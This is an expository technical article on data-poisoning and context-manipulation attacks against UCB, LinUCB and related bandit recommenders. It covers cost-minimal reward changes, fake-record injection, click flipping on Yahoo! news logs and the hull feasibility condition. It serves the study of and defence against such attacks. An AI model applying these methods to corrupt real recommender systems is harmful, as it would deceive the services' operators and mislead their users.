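# Adversarial manipulation of upper-confidence-bound bandits through small input changes

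## How an optimistic bandit algorithm chooses and what an attacker can change

A multi-armed bandit problem is a repeated choice under uncertainty. In each round, an algorithm picks one of several options and sees only that option's reward. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine, because the algorithm is like a gambler choosing among machines with unknown payouts. Researchers call the options arms, and choosing an option is called pulling an arm. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) traces the problem to Thompson's 1933 work on clinical trials, where the arms were treatments and the rounds were patients. The problem has since become much more widespread through online services, because a website faces it each time it selects an advertisement or a news article for a visitor.

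An attacker can mislead an algorithm that learns from feedback by falsifying that feedback. A seller may want a product recommended ahead of better ones, or a political group may want certain readers to see certain articles. Since 2018, researchers have studied how small the falsification can be. Much of this work concerns upper-confidence-bound (UCB) algorithms, which pull the arm with the highest plausible best-case reward.

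### Regret and the UCB index

In the stochastic version of the problem there are K arms, and each pull of arm i yields an independent draw from a fixed distribution with unknown mean μᵢ. Regret, the usual measure of performance, is the expected reward lost by not always pulling the best arm. Let Δᵢ be the amount by which arm i's mean falls short of the best mean, and Nᵢ(T) the number of times the algorithm pulls arm i in T rounds. Then

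regret = Σᵢ Δᵢ · E[Nᵢ(T)].

Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi call this pseudo-regret, to distinguish it from regret measured against the arm with the highest total reward in the actual draws. The total number of rounds T is the horizon. A quantity is sublinear in T, written o(T), if its ratio to T tends to zero. A no-regret algorithm has sublinear regret, so the share of rounds it spends on inferior arms tends to zero as T grows.

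To achieve that, an algorithm must mostly pull the arm that has paid best while still testing the others often enough to notice a mistake. UCB does both by a principle known as optimism in the face of uncertainty. Take all the environments consistent with the data, find the most favourable among them, and act as if it were the true one. For a single arm the most favourable plausible mean is the observed average plus a margin of error. The attack papers mostly use one version of this rule, which Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, obtained from a more general one in Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's survey. After one initial pull of every arm, the algorithm pulls in round t the arm with the largest

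UCB index = μ̂ᵢ + 3σ√(log t / Nᵢ).

Here μ̂ᵢ is the average reward from arm i so far, Nᵢ is the number of pulls behind that average, log is the natural logarithm, and σ is a known noise level. (Technically the rewards are σ²-sub-Gaussian, so that their tails fall off at least as fast as those of a normal distribution with variance σ².)

The second term is the exploration bonus, and its form comes from a tail bound. With noise level σ, the average of N draws falls short of the true mean by more than ε with probability at most exp(−Nε²/2σ²). Setting ε to the bonus, 3σ√(log t / N), makes this bound t^−4.5, which is less than one in a billion by round 101. The true mean therefore almost always lies below the index. An arm with few pulls gets a large bonus because an average of few draws may lie well below the true mean, and only further pulls can show whether it does. Quadrupling the number of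 pulls halves the bonus. The log t factor slowly raises the bonus of an arm that isn't being pulled, so UCB never stops pulling any arm permanently.

Suppose σ = 0.1 and 100 rounds have passed, so t = 101. Arm A has an average of 0.6 over 80 pulls, and arm B has an average of 0.4 over 20. Since log 101 ≈ 4.615, A's bonus is 0.3 × √(4.615/80) ≈ 0.072 and B's is 0.3 × √(4.615/20) ≈ 0.144, which is twice as large because B has a quarter as many pulls. The indices are about 0.672 for A and 0.544 for B. B's larger bonus narrows the gap from 0.2 to 0.128, but the algorithm still pulls A. An attacker who wants it to pull B next has to make up the remaining 0.128 by raising B's average, lowering A's, or tampering with the pull counts that set the bonuses.

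UCB rarely returns to an arm that appears inferior. With the constants above, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's bound on regret becomes a sum over the inferior arms of (36σ²/Δᵢ) log T + 1.8. If 0.6 and 0.4 were the true means of A and B, the bound would allow at most about 92 expected pulls of B in 10,000 rounds. Sampling inferior arms so rarely makes UCB a good algorithm, but it also means an attack can succeed with little manipulation. Once the data make the target arm look best, the algorithm seldom samples the rivals again, so the attacker has to do little to maintain the false impression.

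### Contexts and LinUCB

In a contextual bandit problem, the algorithm sees a context before it chooses an arm. The context is a vector x of d numbers that describes, for example, a news site visitor's age and reading history. The linear version assumes that the expected reward of arm a is the inner product ⟨x, θₐ⟩ of the context with an unknown parameter vector θₐ. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010) introduced LinUCB, which applies UCB to this linear model.

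LinUCB estimates each parameter by ridge regression. The estimate θ̂ minimises the squared prediction errors on the arm's past rounds plus a penalty λ‖θ‖², which keeps the solution stable when there are few data. It has the closed form

θ̂ = V⁻¹ Σ x r, with V = λI + Σ x xᵀ,

where the sums run over the rounds in which the algorithm pulled that arm, r is the reward in each, and I is the identity matrix. The matrix V is a record of how much the algorithm has seen of the arm, and in which directions.

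Around the estimate LinUCB draws a confidence set, the set of parameter vectors it still considers plausible:

C = {θ : (θ − θ̂)ᵀ V (θ − θ̂) ≤ β²}.

This is an ellipsoid centred on θ̂ that is narrower in directions with more data. The radius β must be large enough for the ellipsoid to contain the true parameter in every round with probability 1 − δ. *Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (Garcelon, Tarbouriech and colleagues, 2020) uses β = σ√(d log((1 + L²(1 + n)/λ)/δ)) + S√λ for an arm with n pulls, where L bounds the length of the contexts and S the length of the parameter. Such a guarantee is harder to prove than in ordinary regression because earlier rewards influence which contexts an arm receives later, so the data points are not independent. *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (2011) provided tight confidence sets that hold despite this dependence.

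Optimism now means giving each arm the highest expected reward that any parameter in its ellipsoid would produce. No search is necessary to find it. Every point of the ellipsoid has the form θ̂ + V^(−1/2)u for some vector u of length at most β, so its inner product with x is ⟨x, θ̂⟩ plus the inner product of V^(−1/2)x with u. The second part is largest when u points in the same direction as V^(−1/2)x and has the full length β. Hence

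LinUCB index = max over θ in C of ⟨x, θ⟩ = ⟨x, θ̂⟩ + β√(xᵀV⁻¹x).

The square root is a norm of x, written ‖x‖ with subscript V⁻¹, that gives little weight to directions in which the algorithm has a lot of data. If β = 1 and V is diagonal with entries 100 and 4, the context (1, 0) gets a bonus of 0.1 and the context (0, 1) gets a bonus of 0.5, because the algorithm has hardly any data in the second direction. With a single feature that always equals 1, V is λ + N, and the bonus shrinks like 1/√N, as in ordinary UCB. The 2010 paper has the same formula with a tuning constant in place of β.

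LinUCB pulls the arm whose confidence ellipsoid extends furthest in the direction of the context x. Scaling x by a positive factor multiplies every arm's index by that factor, so the choice stays the same. To change a single choice through the context, an attacker must therefore change the direction of x. Whether any direction favours the target arm depends on the convex hull of the rival arms' ellipsoids, which is the smallest convex set that contains them all.

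### Two linear models

The attack literature uses two linear models, and results for one do not carry over to the other. Garcelon and colleagues use the model just described, in which each arm has its own parameter and all arms share the context of the round. *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (Wang, Xu and Wang, 2021) studies the second model, in which all arms share one parameter θ and each arm a has its own feature vector xₐ. In this second model, LinUCB keeps one estimate and one ellipsoid, and compares how far the ellipsoid extends in each arm's direction.

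A false reward for one arm changes only that arm's estimate when the arms have separate parameters, but it can change other arms' estimates when they share a parameter. Suppose λ = 1 and the algorithm has one record, a reward r from an arm with features (1, 0). Ridge regression gives θ̂ = (r/2, 0), so the predicted reward of an arm with features (1, 1) is also r/2, although the algorithm has never pulled it. Raising the recorded reward by 1 therefore raises that prediction by one half. Wang and colleagues say this coupling is why their model is harder to analyse. It can also hinder the attacker, since lowering one rival arm's estimate may raise another's, and in some environments of this kind no attack of sublinear cost succeeds against LinUCB.

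### What an attacker can change

One way to attack the algorithm is to change rewards already in its log. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) describes a news website that serves visitors by day and updates its bandit algorithm at night. Between the last visit and the update, an attacker with access to the stored data changes some of the recorded clicks, which are the rewards, but leaves the recorded arms unchanged.

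Alternatively, the attacker can intercept rewards as they arrive. In the setup Jun and colleagues study, the algorithm pulls an arm, and the attacker sees the arm and its true reward, subtracts an amount of its choosing (possibly zero), and passes the result to the algorithm. They had in mind distributed systems in which separate modules select the arm, match it with its reward, and update the policy, so that data pass between several modules.

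An attacker can also alter the context, showing the algorithm a false description of the user, but the reward still depends on the user's true context. Garcelon and colleagues consider an attacker who can do this for every visitor and a weaker one who controls a single visitor's machine, for instance through a Trojan horse that alters cookies. They argue that altered cookies are harder to notice than altered clicks, and that a purchase is hard to fake from the user's device. *Learning to Attack* (2026) reports context attacks on five neural contextual bandit algorithms, so the technique extends beyond linear models.

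Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, argue that an attacker cannot realistically rewrite genuine feedback in every round. No one can overwrite the ratings of thousands of real restaurant customers, but anyone can register fake accounts and post invented reviews. Their attacker therefore only adds false records, each consisting of an arm and a reward within the valid range. This attacker is weaker than one who rewrites feedback because it cannot change true records, but stronger because a fake user can review any restaurant, not only the one the system has just recommended. A fake record also raises the pull count Nᵢ, so it shrinks the arm's bonus as well as moving its average. Zeng, Poon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reward Suppression*, restrict the attacker further. Many deployed bandits start from historical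 data (a warm start), and this attacker can add fake records to that history before deployment but can change nothing afterwards.

Some systems train a bandit offline on scores from a reward model, a function that assigns rewards to the data. An attacker can target the reward model itself. In work presented in 2026, Hosseini and colleagues perturb it before training, with no live interaction afterward.

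Finally, an attacker can change the action after the algorithm chooses it. In *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Lai, 2020), the attacker replaces the chosen arm with another, and the algorithm credits the resulting reward to the arm it chose. The related-work survey in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) sorts attacks on linear contextual bandits into reward, context and action poisoning. Injected records and altered reward models do not fit neatly into any of these categories.

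These attacks differ from the textbook "adversarial bandit" problem, in which an opponent sets the true rewards and regret compares the algorithm with the best fixed arm on those rewards. Under an attack, the algorithm observes false rewards in place of the true ones. It may therefore have low regret on the rewards it observes but very high regret on the true rewards.

### Goals and costs

The attacker has a target arm, and every other arm is a rival. (Some papers allow a set of target arms.) One possible goal is to change a single decision. Liu and Shroff's offline attacker, for example, wants the target pulled in round T + 1, right after the update, with probability at least 1 − δ. The goal is stated as a probability because some algorithms randomise. UCB does not, so against UCB the target's index only has to exceed every rival's by some margin ξ > 0.

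The more ambitious goal is to make the algorithm pull the target arm in T − o(T) rounds, that is, in all but a sublinear number. If the other arms are pulled √T times in total, for example, they account for 1,000 of a million rounds. Attacks that alter rewards as they arrive can achieve this with a total change to the rewards that grows only logarithmically with T. Liu and Shroff set a slightly weaker goal in their online setting, a number of target pulls proportional to T, which is still enough to give the algorithm linear regret.

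A whole-run attack counts as a success only if its total cost is also sublinear. Without that condition the problem would be trivial, since an attacker could succeed by altering everything. Garcelon and colleagues add that the cost of such an attack might exceed the victim's loss.

The "cost" of an attack can be measured in several ways, and the choice affects which attacks are efficient. For changes to rewards, the usual measures are the sum of absolute changes and the Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of squared changes). Altering twenty rewards by 0.1 each and altering one reward by 2 have the same absolute sum, 2, but their Euclidean norms are about 0.45 and 2. An attacker who wants a small Euclidean norm therefore does better to spread the change over many rewards. Neither measure suits fake reviews, because posting a one-star review takes about as much effort as posting a three-star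 one. Both papers on injection therefore count the injected records. For comparison with older work, the 2025 paper also reports the sum of the distances between each fake reward and its arm's true mean.

### What the attacker knows

| What changes | Goal | Cost | Assumed knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged rewards (Liu and Shroff) | One decision | Euclidean norm of the changes | The algorithm and the log |
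| Arriving rewards, UCB (Jun and colleagues) | Whole run | Sum of absolute changes | The algorithm, σ, each pulled arm and its true reward |
| Arriving rewards, one parameter per arm (Garcelon and colleagues) | Whole run | Sum of absolute changes | σ and L, each context, pulled arm and true reward |
| Arriving rewards, shared parameter (Wang and colleagues) | Whole run | Sum of absolute changes | The true θ in one version of the attack, not in the other |
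| Every user's context (Garcelon and colleagues) | Whole run | Summed length of the changes | LinUCB's internal state and a lower bound on the target arms' rewards |
| One user's context (Garcelon and colleagues) | One decision, at each visit | Length of the change | All of the algorithm's parameters |
| Records injected during the run (Zeng and colleagues, 2025) | Whole run | Number of records; summed deviation from true means | For UCB: pull counts, averages, σ, T and the reward range |
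| Records injected before deployment (Zeng and colleagues, 2026) | Whole run | Number of records | The genuine log, the policy, T and the reward range |

An attacker who knew the true mean rewards could wait until the algorithm pulled a rival arm, then subtract just enough from the reward to push that arm's mean below the target's. Any no-regret algorithm would then settle on the target. Jun and colleagues use this "oracle" attack as a benchmark and design an attack that comes close to it using only observed rewards. Liu and Lai's attack on actions doesn't need the true means either. Liu and Shroff showed that an attacker who changes rewards as they arrive may not even need to know which algorithm is running.

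Attacks on contexts require much more access to the algorithm. The attacker changes the context before the algorithm chooses an arm, so they must predict which arm a given context would trigger, and this requires knowing the algorithm's estimates and confidence ellipsoids. Security researchers call this a white-box setting. It is a strong assumption about a commercial recommender. Garcelon and colleagues also concede that authentication and encryption usually protect the channels that any attacker who intercepts data would have to tap. Their single-user attack doesn't require tapping every channel, but it still requires access to the algorithm's internals.

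The order of moves can matter as much as the amount of information. In related work on "corrupted" bandits, the adversary must fix its changes to all arms before the algorithm chooses, and robust algorithms exist for that case. In attacks that alter rewards as they arrive, the adversary sees which arm was pulled first and can limit its changes to rounds in which the algorithm pulls an arm other than the target. Liu and Shroff attribute the opposite conclusions of the two lines of work to this difference.

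## Changing logged rewards to flip the next choice

Liu and Shroff treat their attack on a stored log as an optimisation problem. The attacker waits until the log of T records is complete, then calculates the smallest changes to the rewards that will make the algorithm pull the target arm in round T + 1. The attacker adds eₛ, which may be positive or negative, to the reward in record s.

### The smallest change as a quadratic program

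Let k be the target arm, Nᵢ the number of records for arm i, and μ̃ᵢ arm i's average reward after the attack. The cheapest attack on UCB solves

minimise Σₛ eₛ²

subject to μ̃ₖ + 3σ√(log(T + 1)/Nₖ) ≥ μ̃ᵢ + 3σ√(log(T + 1)/Nᵢ) + ξ for every rival i.

Minimising the sum of squares is the same as minimising the Euclidean norm. Without the margin ξ, no smallest successful attack would exist, because the attacker could always shrink a successful one slightly and still succeed.

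The bonuses depend only on σ, the round number and the pull counts, so rewriting rewards doesn't change them. Adding eₛ to one of arm i's rewards moves that arm's average by eₛ/Nᵢ. Each constraint is therefore linear in the changes, and the successful attacks form a convex polyhedron. The attacker has to find the point in this set nearest to the origin, which represents the unaltered log. There is exactly one such point, and there are no other local minima. This is a quadratic program, meaning it has a quadratic objective and linear constraints, and standard software solves it quickly.

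### Two arms in closed form

In the earlier two-arm example, arm A has an average reward of 0.6 over 80 records, arm B has an average of 0.4 over 20, and A's index exceeds B's by g = 0.128. The attacker wants the algorithm to choose B next, and the margin ξ is small enough to ignore.

Suppose the attacker raises B's average by u and lowers A's by v, so that u + v = g. The cheapest way to move the average of N records by u is to change every record by u, which adds Nu² to the sum of squares; any uneven split adds more. With n₁ records for A and n₂ for B, the attacker therefore minimises n₁v² + n₂u². At the minimum n₁v = n₂u, which gives u = g·n₁/(n₁ + n₂) and v = g·n₂/(n₁ + n₂). Substituting these back gives

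least Euclidean cost = g / √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂).

In the example, 1/80 + 1/20 = 1/16, so the Euclidean norm of the changes is 0.128 / √(1/16) = 0.512. The attacker raises each of B's rewards by about 0.102 and lowers each of A's by about 0.026. B's average moves four times as far as A's because B has a quarter as many records.

An attacker who wants to minimise the sum of absolute changes should change only B's rewards, because altering one of them moves B's average four times as far as the same alteration would move A's. Raising B's average by the full 0.128 takes a total change of 20 × 0.128 = 2.56, whether the attacker spreads it over all 20 of B's records or adds it to one. To keep the largest single change as small as possible, the attacker should instead alter every reward in the log by the same amount, raising B's by 0.064 and lowering A's by 0.064.

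| Quantity minimised | Change to each B reward | Change to each A reward | Sum of absolute changes | Euclidean norm | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean norm | +0.102 | −0.026 | 4.10 | 0.512 | 0.102 |
| Sum of absolute changes (spread evenly) | +0.128 | 0 | 2.56 | 0.572 | 0.128 |
| Largest change | +0.064 | −0.064 | 6.40 | 0.640 | 0.064 |

The index gap is a linear function of the changes, with a weight of 1/20 on each of B's records and −1/80 on each of A's. Each of the three minima is g divided by the dual norm of these weights. For the Euclidean measure, the dual norm is the Euclidean norm of the weights, 1/4. For the sum of absolute changes it is the largest absolute weight, 1/20, and for the largest absolute change it is the sum of the absolute weights, 2.

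*Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) solves a more general version of the problem, in which actions also affect future states, and bounds the size of the required change under a family of norms. With a single state and no future rewards, the upper bound reduces to half the gap times T for the sum of absolute changes, half the gap times √T for the Euclidean norm, and half the gap for the largest change. For a gap of 0.128 and T = 100, these are 6.4, 0.64 and 0.064, the bottom row of the table. Only the last is the true minimum. The first two bounds grow with the size of the whole log, but the smallest Euclidean change that works depends mostly on how many records the less-sampled arm has.

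With more than two arms, the level L to which the attacker raises the target's index determines the rest of the solution. The attacker lowers any rival index above L − ξ to L − ξ and leaves the others alone. If the attacker minimizes the Euclidean norm of the reward changes, the best L is the one at which the total reward added to the target equals the total taken from the rivals.

These minimal attacks may change only one decision. After the Euclidean attack, both indices in the example are about 0.646. If the algorithm pulls B, receives a genuine reward of 0.4 and updates immediately, B's index drops to 0.638 and the algorithm returns to A. The attack is more useful against the news website in Liu and Shroff's scenario, which updates only at night and therefore follows the same policy all the next day.

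### Algorithms that choose at random

The same method works on randomised algorithms, with a different constraint. The ε-greedy algorithm usually pulls the arm with the highest average, but with a small probability α it picks an arm uniformly at random. The attacker can't influence the random picks, so the constraint only requires the target arm to have the highest average. With K arms, the algorithm then pulls the target with probability 1 − α(K − 1)/K.

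Thompson sampling draws a random value for each arm from a probability distribution that represents its beliefs about the arm's mean, then pulls the arm with the highest draw. With normally distributed rewards, the usual distribution for arm i has mean μ̃ᵢ and variance σ²/Nᵢ. The exact probability that the target wins is an awkward integral. Liu and Shroff therefore add up the probabilities that each rival's draw beats the target's, and require the total to be at most δ:

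Σᵢ Φ( −(μ̃ₖ − μ̃ᵢ) / (σ√(1/Nᵢ + 1/Nₖ)) ) ≤ δ,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. They prove that this constraint is convex as long as the target's average is at least as high as every rival's. It is stricter than necessary with several rivals, so the resulting attack may cost slightly more than the true minimum. (Their printed formula has σ³ where this one has σ, because they divide the mean of the distribution by σ². The two agree only when σ = 1.)

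In the two-arm example with δ = 0.05, B's average would have to exceed A's by 1.645 × 0.1 × 0.25 ≈ 0.041. The attacker would have to shift the averages by 0.241 in total, which takes reward changes with a Euclidean norm of about 0.96. This is nearly twice the norm needed against UCB, where B's larger bonus already covers part of the gap.

### Why the attack on UCB is so cheap

Liu and Shroff tested all three attacks on simulated bandits with five arms. The target arm's mean reward was 0, the other four means came from a uniform distribution on [0, 1], and the noise was normal with σ = 0.1. In each of 1,000 trials, they ran the algorithm for 1,000 rounds and then solved the optimisation problem with δ = 0.05 and ξ = 0.001. Every attack succeeded. The "poisoning effort ratio", which is the Euclidean norm of the reward changes divided by that of the original rewards, was below 10% for ε-greedy,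 below 5% for Thompson sampling and below 2% for UCB.

UCB's figure is lowest partly because UCB collected the log. Han, Khamaru and Zhang (2024), in *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits*, analyse UCB by comparing it with an idealised version that runs in continuous time without noise. That version always pulls the arm with the highest index, and pulling an arm lowers its index, so all arms have the same index at every moment. A real run only approximates this, but its indices also tend to end close together, even when the means are far apart.

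By a rough calculation, the target's index before noise can be within about 0.04 of the best arm's in this experiment. The best of four means drawn from [0, 1] averages 0.8, and after 1,000 rounds an arm with that mean and 980 pulls has an index of about 0.825. A target with a mean of 0 and a single pull has an index of 0.789, all of it from the bonus. The attacker can close the gap by adding 0.04 to the target's one logged reward, in a log whose Euclidean norm is about 25. Against ε-greedy, which has no bonus, the attacker has to make up the full 0.8. Low ratios against UCB are therefore weak evidence of a lasting takeover, since UCB was close to trying the target again anyway.

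### Rewards with a fixed range

If rewards can take any value, an attack on UCB always exists. The attacker can leave the target alone and lower each rival's rewards until its index is far enough below the target's. Liu and Shroff's proof rests on this construction. (It also describes the set of successful attacks as compact, which is wrong because rewards can fall without limit, but a cheapest attack exists all the same, since the set is closed and larger changes cost more.)

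Most real feedback has a fixed range, such as one to five stars. The most the attacker can then do is give every target record the maximum reward and every rival record the minimum. An attack exists only if, for every rival,

rival's bonus − target's bonus ≤ (maximum reward − minimum reward) − ξ.

For rewards between 0 and 1, σ = 0.5 is a valid noise level. With that σ, in round 101 a rival with 4 records has a bonus of about 1.61, and a target with 80 records has a bonus of about 0.36. Even if every logged reward for the target were 1, its index would be only 1.36, which is less than the rival's bonus alone, so no change to the logged rewards within that range can make UCB choose the target. Such a case is unlikely in a log that UCB collected, because UCB would have chosen the rival again before the bonuses became so different. It is more likely when another policy collected the data or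 when the site has only just added the rival. An attacker who can insert records, like the one Zeng and colleagues study, can still succeed by adding records for the rival, which shrinks its bonus.

The range of the rewards also matters in reinforcement learning. In *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022) show that changing rewards alone is always enough when rewards are unbounded, but cannot succeed for some environments and target policies when rewards are confined to [0, 1]. This impossibility result is partly due to the fact that their attacker isn't allowed to change the rewards of the target actions, a restriction that Liu and Shroff's offline attacker doesn't face.

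Clicks are harder still to manipulate, since the attacker can only change a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. For ordinary UCB, the attacker only has to count flips. If a gap of 0.128 arose in click data with 80 records for A and 20 for B, changing three of B's 0s to 1s would close it, whereas changing only A's 1s to 0s would take eleven flips. With contexts, each flip pushes the model in a different direction, so the attacker may have to search through combinations of flips. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* studies a related problem, flipping labels that record which of two responses a person preferred. Even deciding whether any set of those flips brings the trained model close enough to the attacker's goal is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time.

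### Logged rewards with contexts

The optimisation approach to attacking bandits began with contextual algorithms. *Data Poisoning Attacks in Contextual Bandits* (Ma, Jun and colleagues, 2018) introduced the nightly-update scenario that Liu and Shroff later adopted. The attacker picks both a target arm and a target context x, for example a particular article and readers with a certain political profile. The victim is a LinUCB-style algorithm with a separate parameter vector for each arm.

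The problem is again a quadratic program because, as before, the matrix V that determines an arm's bonus depends on the logged contexts but not on the rewards, and the ridge estimate is linear in the rewards. If the attacker adds eₛ to the reward in a record with context xₛ, the arm's index at x changes by (xₛᵀV⁻¹x)·eₛ. The factor xₛᵀV⁻¹x replaces 1/N in the two-arm formula. With two arms, the smallest change needed, measured in Euclidean norm, is the index gap divided by the square root of the sum of the squares of these factors over all the records of both arms.

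These factors also determine which rewards the attacker should change. The factor is usually large and positive for a record whose context resembles x, and negative for one whose context points the opposite way. To lower a rival arm's score for the target user, the attacker lowers that arm's rewards from similar users and raises its rewards from very different ones. The solutions Ma and colleagues computed follow this pattern, with the signs reversed for the target arm.

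Ma and colleagues prove that an attack here is impossible, even with unbounded rewards, exactly when some rival arm meets two conditions. First, x is orthogonal to every logged context for both the target and that rival. Second, the target's bonus at x is smaller than the rival's bonus plus the margin. When x is orthogonal to all of an arm's logged contexts, ridge regression predicts a reward of 0 at x regardless of the arm's logged rewards. The comparison between the two arms then depends only on their bonuses, which the attacker can't change.

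In one example from Ma and colleagues, the target's only logged context is (2, 0, 0) and a rival's is (0, 2, 0). A user with context (0, 0, 1) is orthogonal to both, and the two bonuses are equal, so changing the logged rewards can never give the target the required lead. Collecting more data makes the algorithm more accurate on honest records, but it also usually removes such safe contexts. Ma and colleagues note that with an abundant log, only the zero vector is safe from attack.

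Ma and colleagues ran simulations with five arms, ten features and 1,000 logged records, with noise σ = 0.1. The victim was OFUL, a version of LinUCB that calculates the radius of each confidence ellipsoid from the data. In each of 100 trials, the target was the arm with the lowest index at a random context. Every attack succeeded, with a median effort ratio of 0.26. This ratio compares the size of the changes with the size of the rewards. It doesn't count records, so it doesn't support the paper's interpretation that the attacker needs to manipulate about 26% of the rewards. A Euclidean solution typically makes small changes to nearly every record of the arms it affects.

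In one trial, the attacker's target was arm 2. The five arms' indices were 0.204, 0.097, 0.959, 0.507 and 0.818 before the attack, and 0.204, 0.605, 0.604, 0.507 and 0.604 afterwards. The attacker had raised arm 2's index and lowered those of arms 3 and 5 to just below it. The indices of arms 1 and 4 were already lower and did not change.

### Flipping clicks on Yahoo! news

Ma and colleagues also attacked a log of real clicks recorded on Yahoo!'s front page in May 2009. They chose a period of just over three hours in which the pool of 20 articles stayed the same, and described each visitor by six features. They took three target contexts from the test data: the most common one (5,508 visits), one of medium frequency (106 visits) and one that appeared once. The target article was always the one with the lowest index for that context.

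To avoid a combinatorial search, the researchers let the altered rewards take any value between 0 and 1, solved the resulting convex problem, and then rounded each reward to 0 or 1. They tried 10,000 rounding thresholds and, among those that still made the algorithm choose the target, kept the one with the fewest flips. This took 82 flips for the most common context, 9 for the moderately common one and 19 for the rarest. Fewer might have worked, since rounding doesn't guarantee the smallest number. The paper reports the flip counts as 1.0%, 0.1% and 0.2% of 8,000 training visits, but its totals for the whole period and the test set imply 80,000 training visits, which would make the percentages ten times smaller.

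Every flip changed a reward for the target article from 0 to 1. Most visitors hadn't clicked, so rival articles had few clicks to remove. The best thresholds were also low, between 0.04 and 0.2, so a rival's genuine click would have stayed a 1 unless the solver had lowered it almost to 0.

An attack aimed at one kind of user also changes what others see. Ma and colleagues measured this side effect as the share of contexts for which the algorithm's choice changes. In simulations with five arms, the median share fell from 0.435 to 0.035 as the number of features grew. In the Yahoo! test, the attacks on the most common and the rarest context changed the recommended article for 54% and 50% of test visitors, which a website would almost certainly notice. The attack on the context of middling frequency, which used nine flips, changed it for 7.5%.

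## When a changed context can make the target arm win

An attacker who can't alter the log can still change the description of the user for whom the algorithm is about to choose. In Garcelon and colleagues' single-user attack, the attacker shows LinUCB a false context z in place of one user's true context x. The attacker wants the z closest to x that makes the target arm win, but such a z may not exist, depending on how the arms' confidence ellipsoids lie relative to one another. The condition below is for arms with separate parameters; Wang and colleagues found a different one for arms that share a parameter.

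### The hull condition

An arm's index at z is the largest value of ⟨z, θ⟩ over all θ in its ellipsoid. The attack is feasible if, for some z, the target's index exceeds every rival's by at least the margin ξ > 0. Let H be the convex hull of all the rivals' ellipsoids. Garcelon and colleagues' Theorem 1 is then:

The attack is feasible exactly when the target's ellipsoid contains a point outside H.

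If there are several target arms, H covers only the non-target arms, and only one target arm's ellipsoid has to extend beyond H.

This condition does not depend on the user's true context or on the margin ξ. The true context affects only how large a change the attacker must make. The margin doesn't matter because doubling z doubles every index, so the attacker can scale any positive lead up to ξ.

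To prove the theorem, suppose first that the target's ellipsoid contains a point θ outside H. Since H is closed, bounded and convex, it has a single point p nearest to θ. Let v = θ − p. No point of H lies further in the direction of v than p does, because moving from p a little way towards such a point would bring us closer to θ. Every point q in H therefore satisfies

⟨v, q⟩ ≤ ⟨v, p⟩ = ⟨v, θ⟩ − ‖v‖².

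A hyperplane perpendicular to v separates θ from H. If the attacker shows z = v, the target's index is at least ⟨v, θ⟩ and every rival's is at most ⟨v, θ⟩ − ‖v‖², so the target leads by at least ‖v‖². Multiplying v by ξ/‖v‖² makes the lead at least ξ.

Now suppose that H contains the target's whole ellipsoid. Take any z, and let θ be the point of the target's ellipsoid at which ⟨z, θ⟩ is largest. Because θ is in H, it is a weighted average Σ λᵢθᵢ of points from the rivals' ellipsoids, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. Then

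⟨z, θ⟩ = Σ λᵢ⟨z, θᵢ⟩.

A weighted average can't exceed its largest term, so at least one rival has an index as high as the target's, and the attacker can achieve a tie at best. Different rivals may block the target in different contexts, so the attack can be infeasible even if each rival loses to the target for some users.

The proof in the paper's appendix mistakenly applies the separation theorem to θ and the target's own ellipsoid. No hyperplane can separate the two, because that ellipsoid contains θ. The theorem is still correct, because the set to separate from θ is the hull, which the next line of the proof does use.

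Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, study the same geometry with points in place of ellipsoids. The output layer of a language model has a weight vector for each word. In the simplest version, the most probable word is the one whose vector has the largest inner product with the layer's input. A word whose vector lies inside the convex hull of the other words' vectors can therefore never be the most probable.

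### An example in the plane

Suppose there are two features and two rival arms. The rivals' confidence sets are discs of radius 0.2 centred on (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the target's is a disc of radius r centred on (0.4, 0.4). At a context u of length 1, each arm's index is ⟨u, centre⟩ plus the radius of its disc.

The hull of the rivals' discs consists of all points within 0.2 of the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The target's centre is 0.2/√2 ≈ 0.1414 from this segment, on the side nearer the origin, so it lies inside the hull, 0.2 − 0.1414 = 0.0586 from the edge. If r is at most 0.0586, the hull contains the target's whole disc and no context can make the target win. If r is larger, the disc extends beyond the hull towards the origin, and the context (−1, −1) makes the target win.

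With r = 0.1, for example, the target's index at (−1, −1) is −0.8 + 0.1√2 ≈ −0.659, and each rival's is −1 + 0.2√2 ≈ −0.717. All three arms score poorly for this imaginary user, but the target scores highest. The attacker has to choose the context's direction precisely, because the target wins only within about 3.3 degrees of this diagonal. With r = 0.05, the target's index is about −0.729 and the attack fails.

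### When some contexts are not allowed

Theorem 1 allows the attacker to show any vector, which is more freedom than a real attacker is likely to have. Garcelon and colleagues assume that honest contexts have length at most L and give every arm an expected reward above 0 and at most 1. If the disc centres are the true parameters, the expected rewards at (−1, −1) are −1, −1 and −0.8, so no honest user could have this context. Features such as ages and visit counts are never negative, so a website could automatically reject negative values. The honest contexts in Garcelon and colleagues' synthetic data also have no negative entries, because they were drawn from a folded normal distribution (the absolute values of normal draws).

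If the attacker can only show non-negative features, the best direction in the example is (1, 1). At unit length, the target's lead there is

0.8/√2 + r − (1/√2 + 0.2) = r − 0.3414.

Every other non-negative direction is worse because it favours one of the rivals. The attack now requires r to exceed 0.341, almost six times the earlier threshold.

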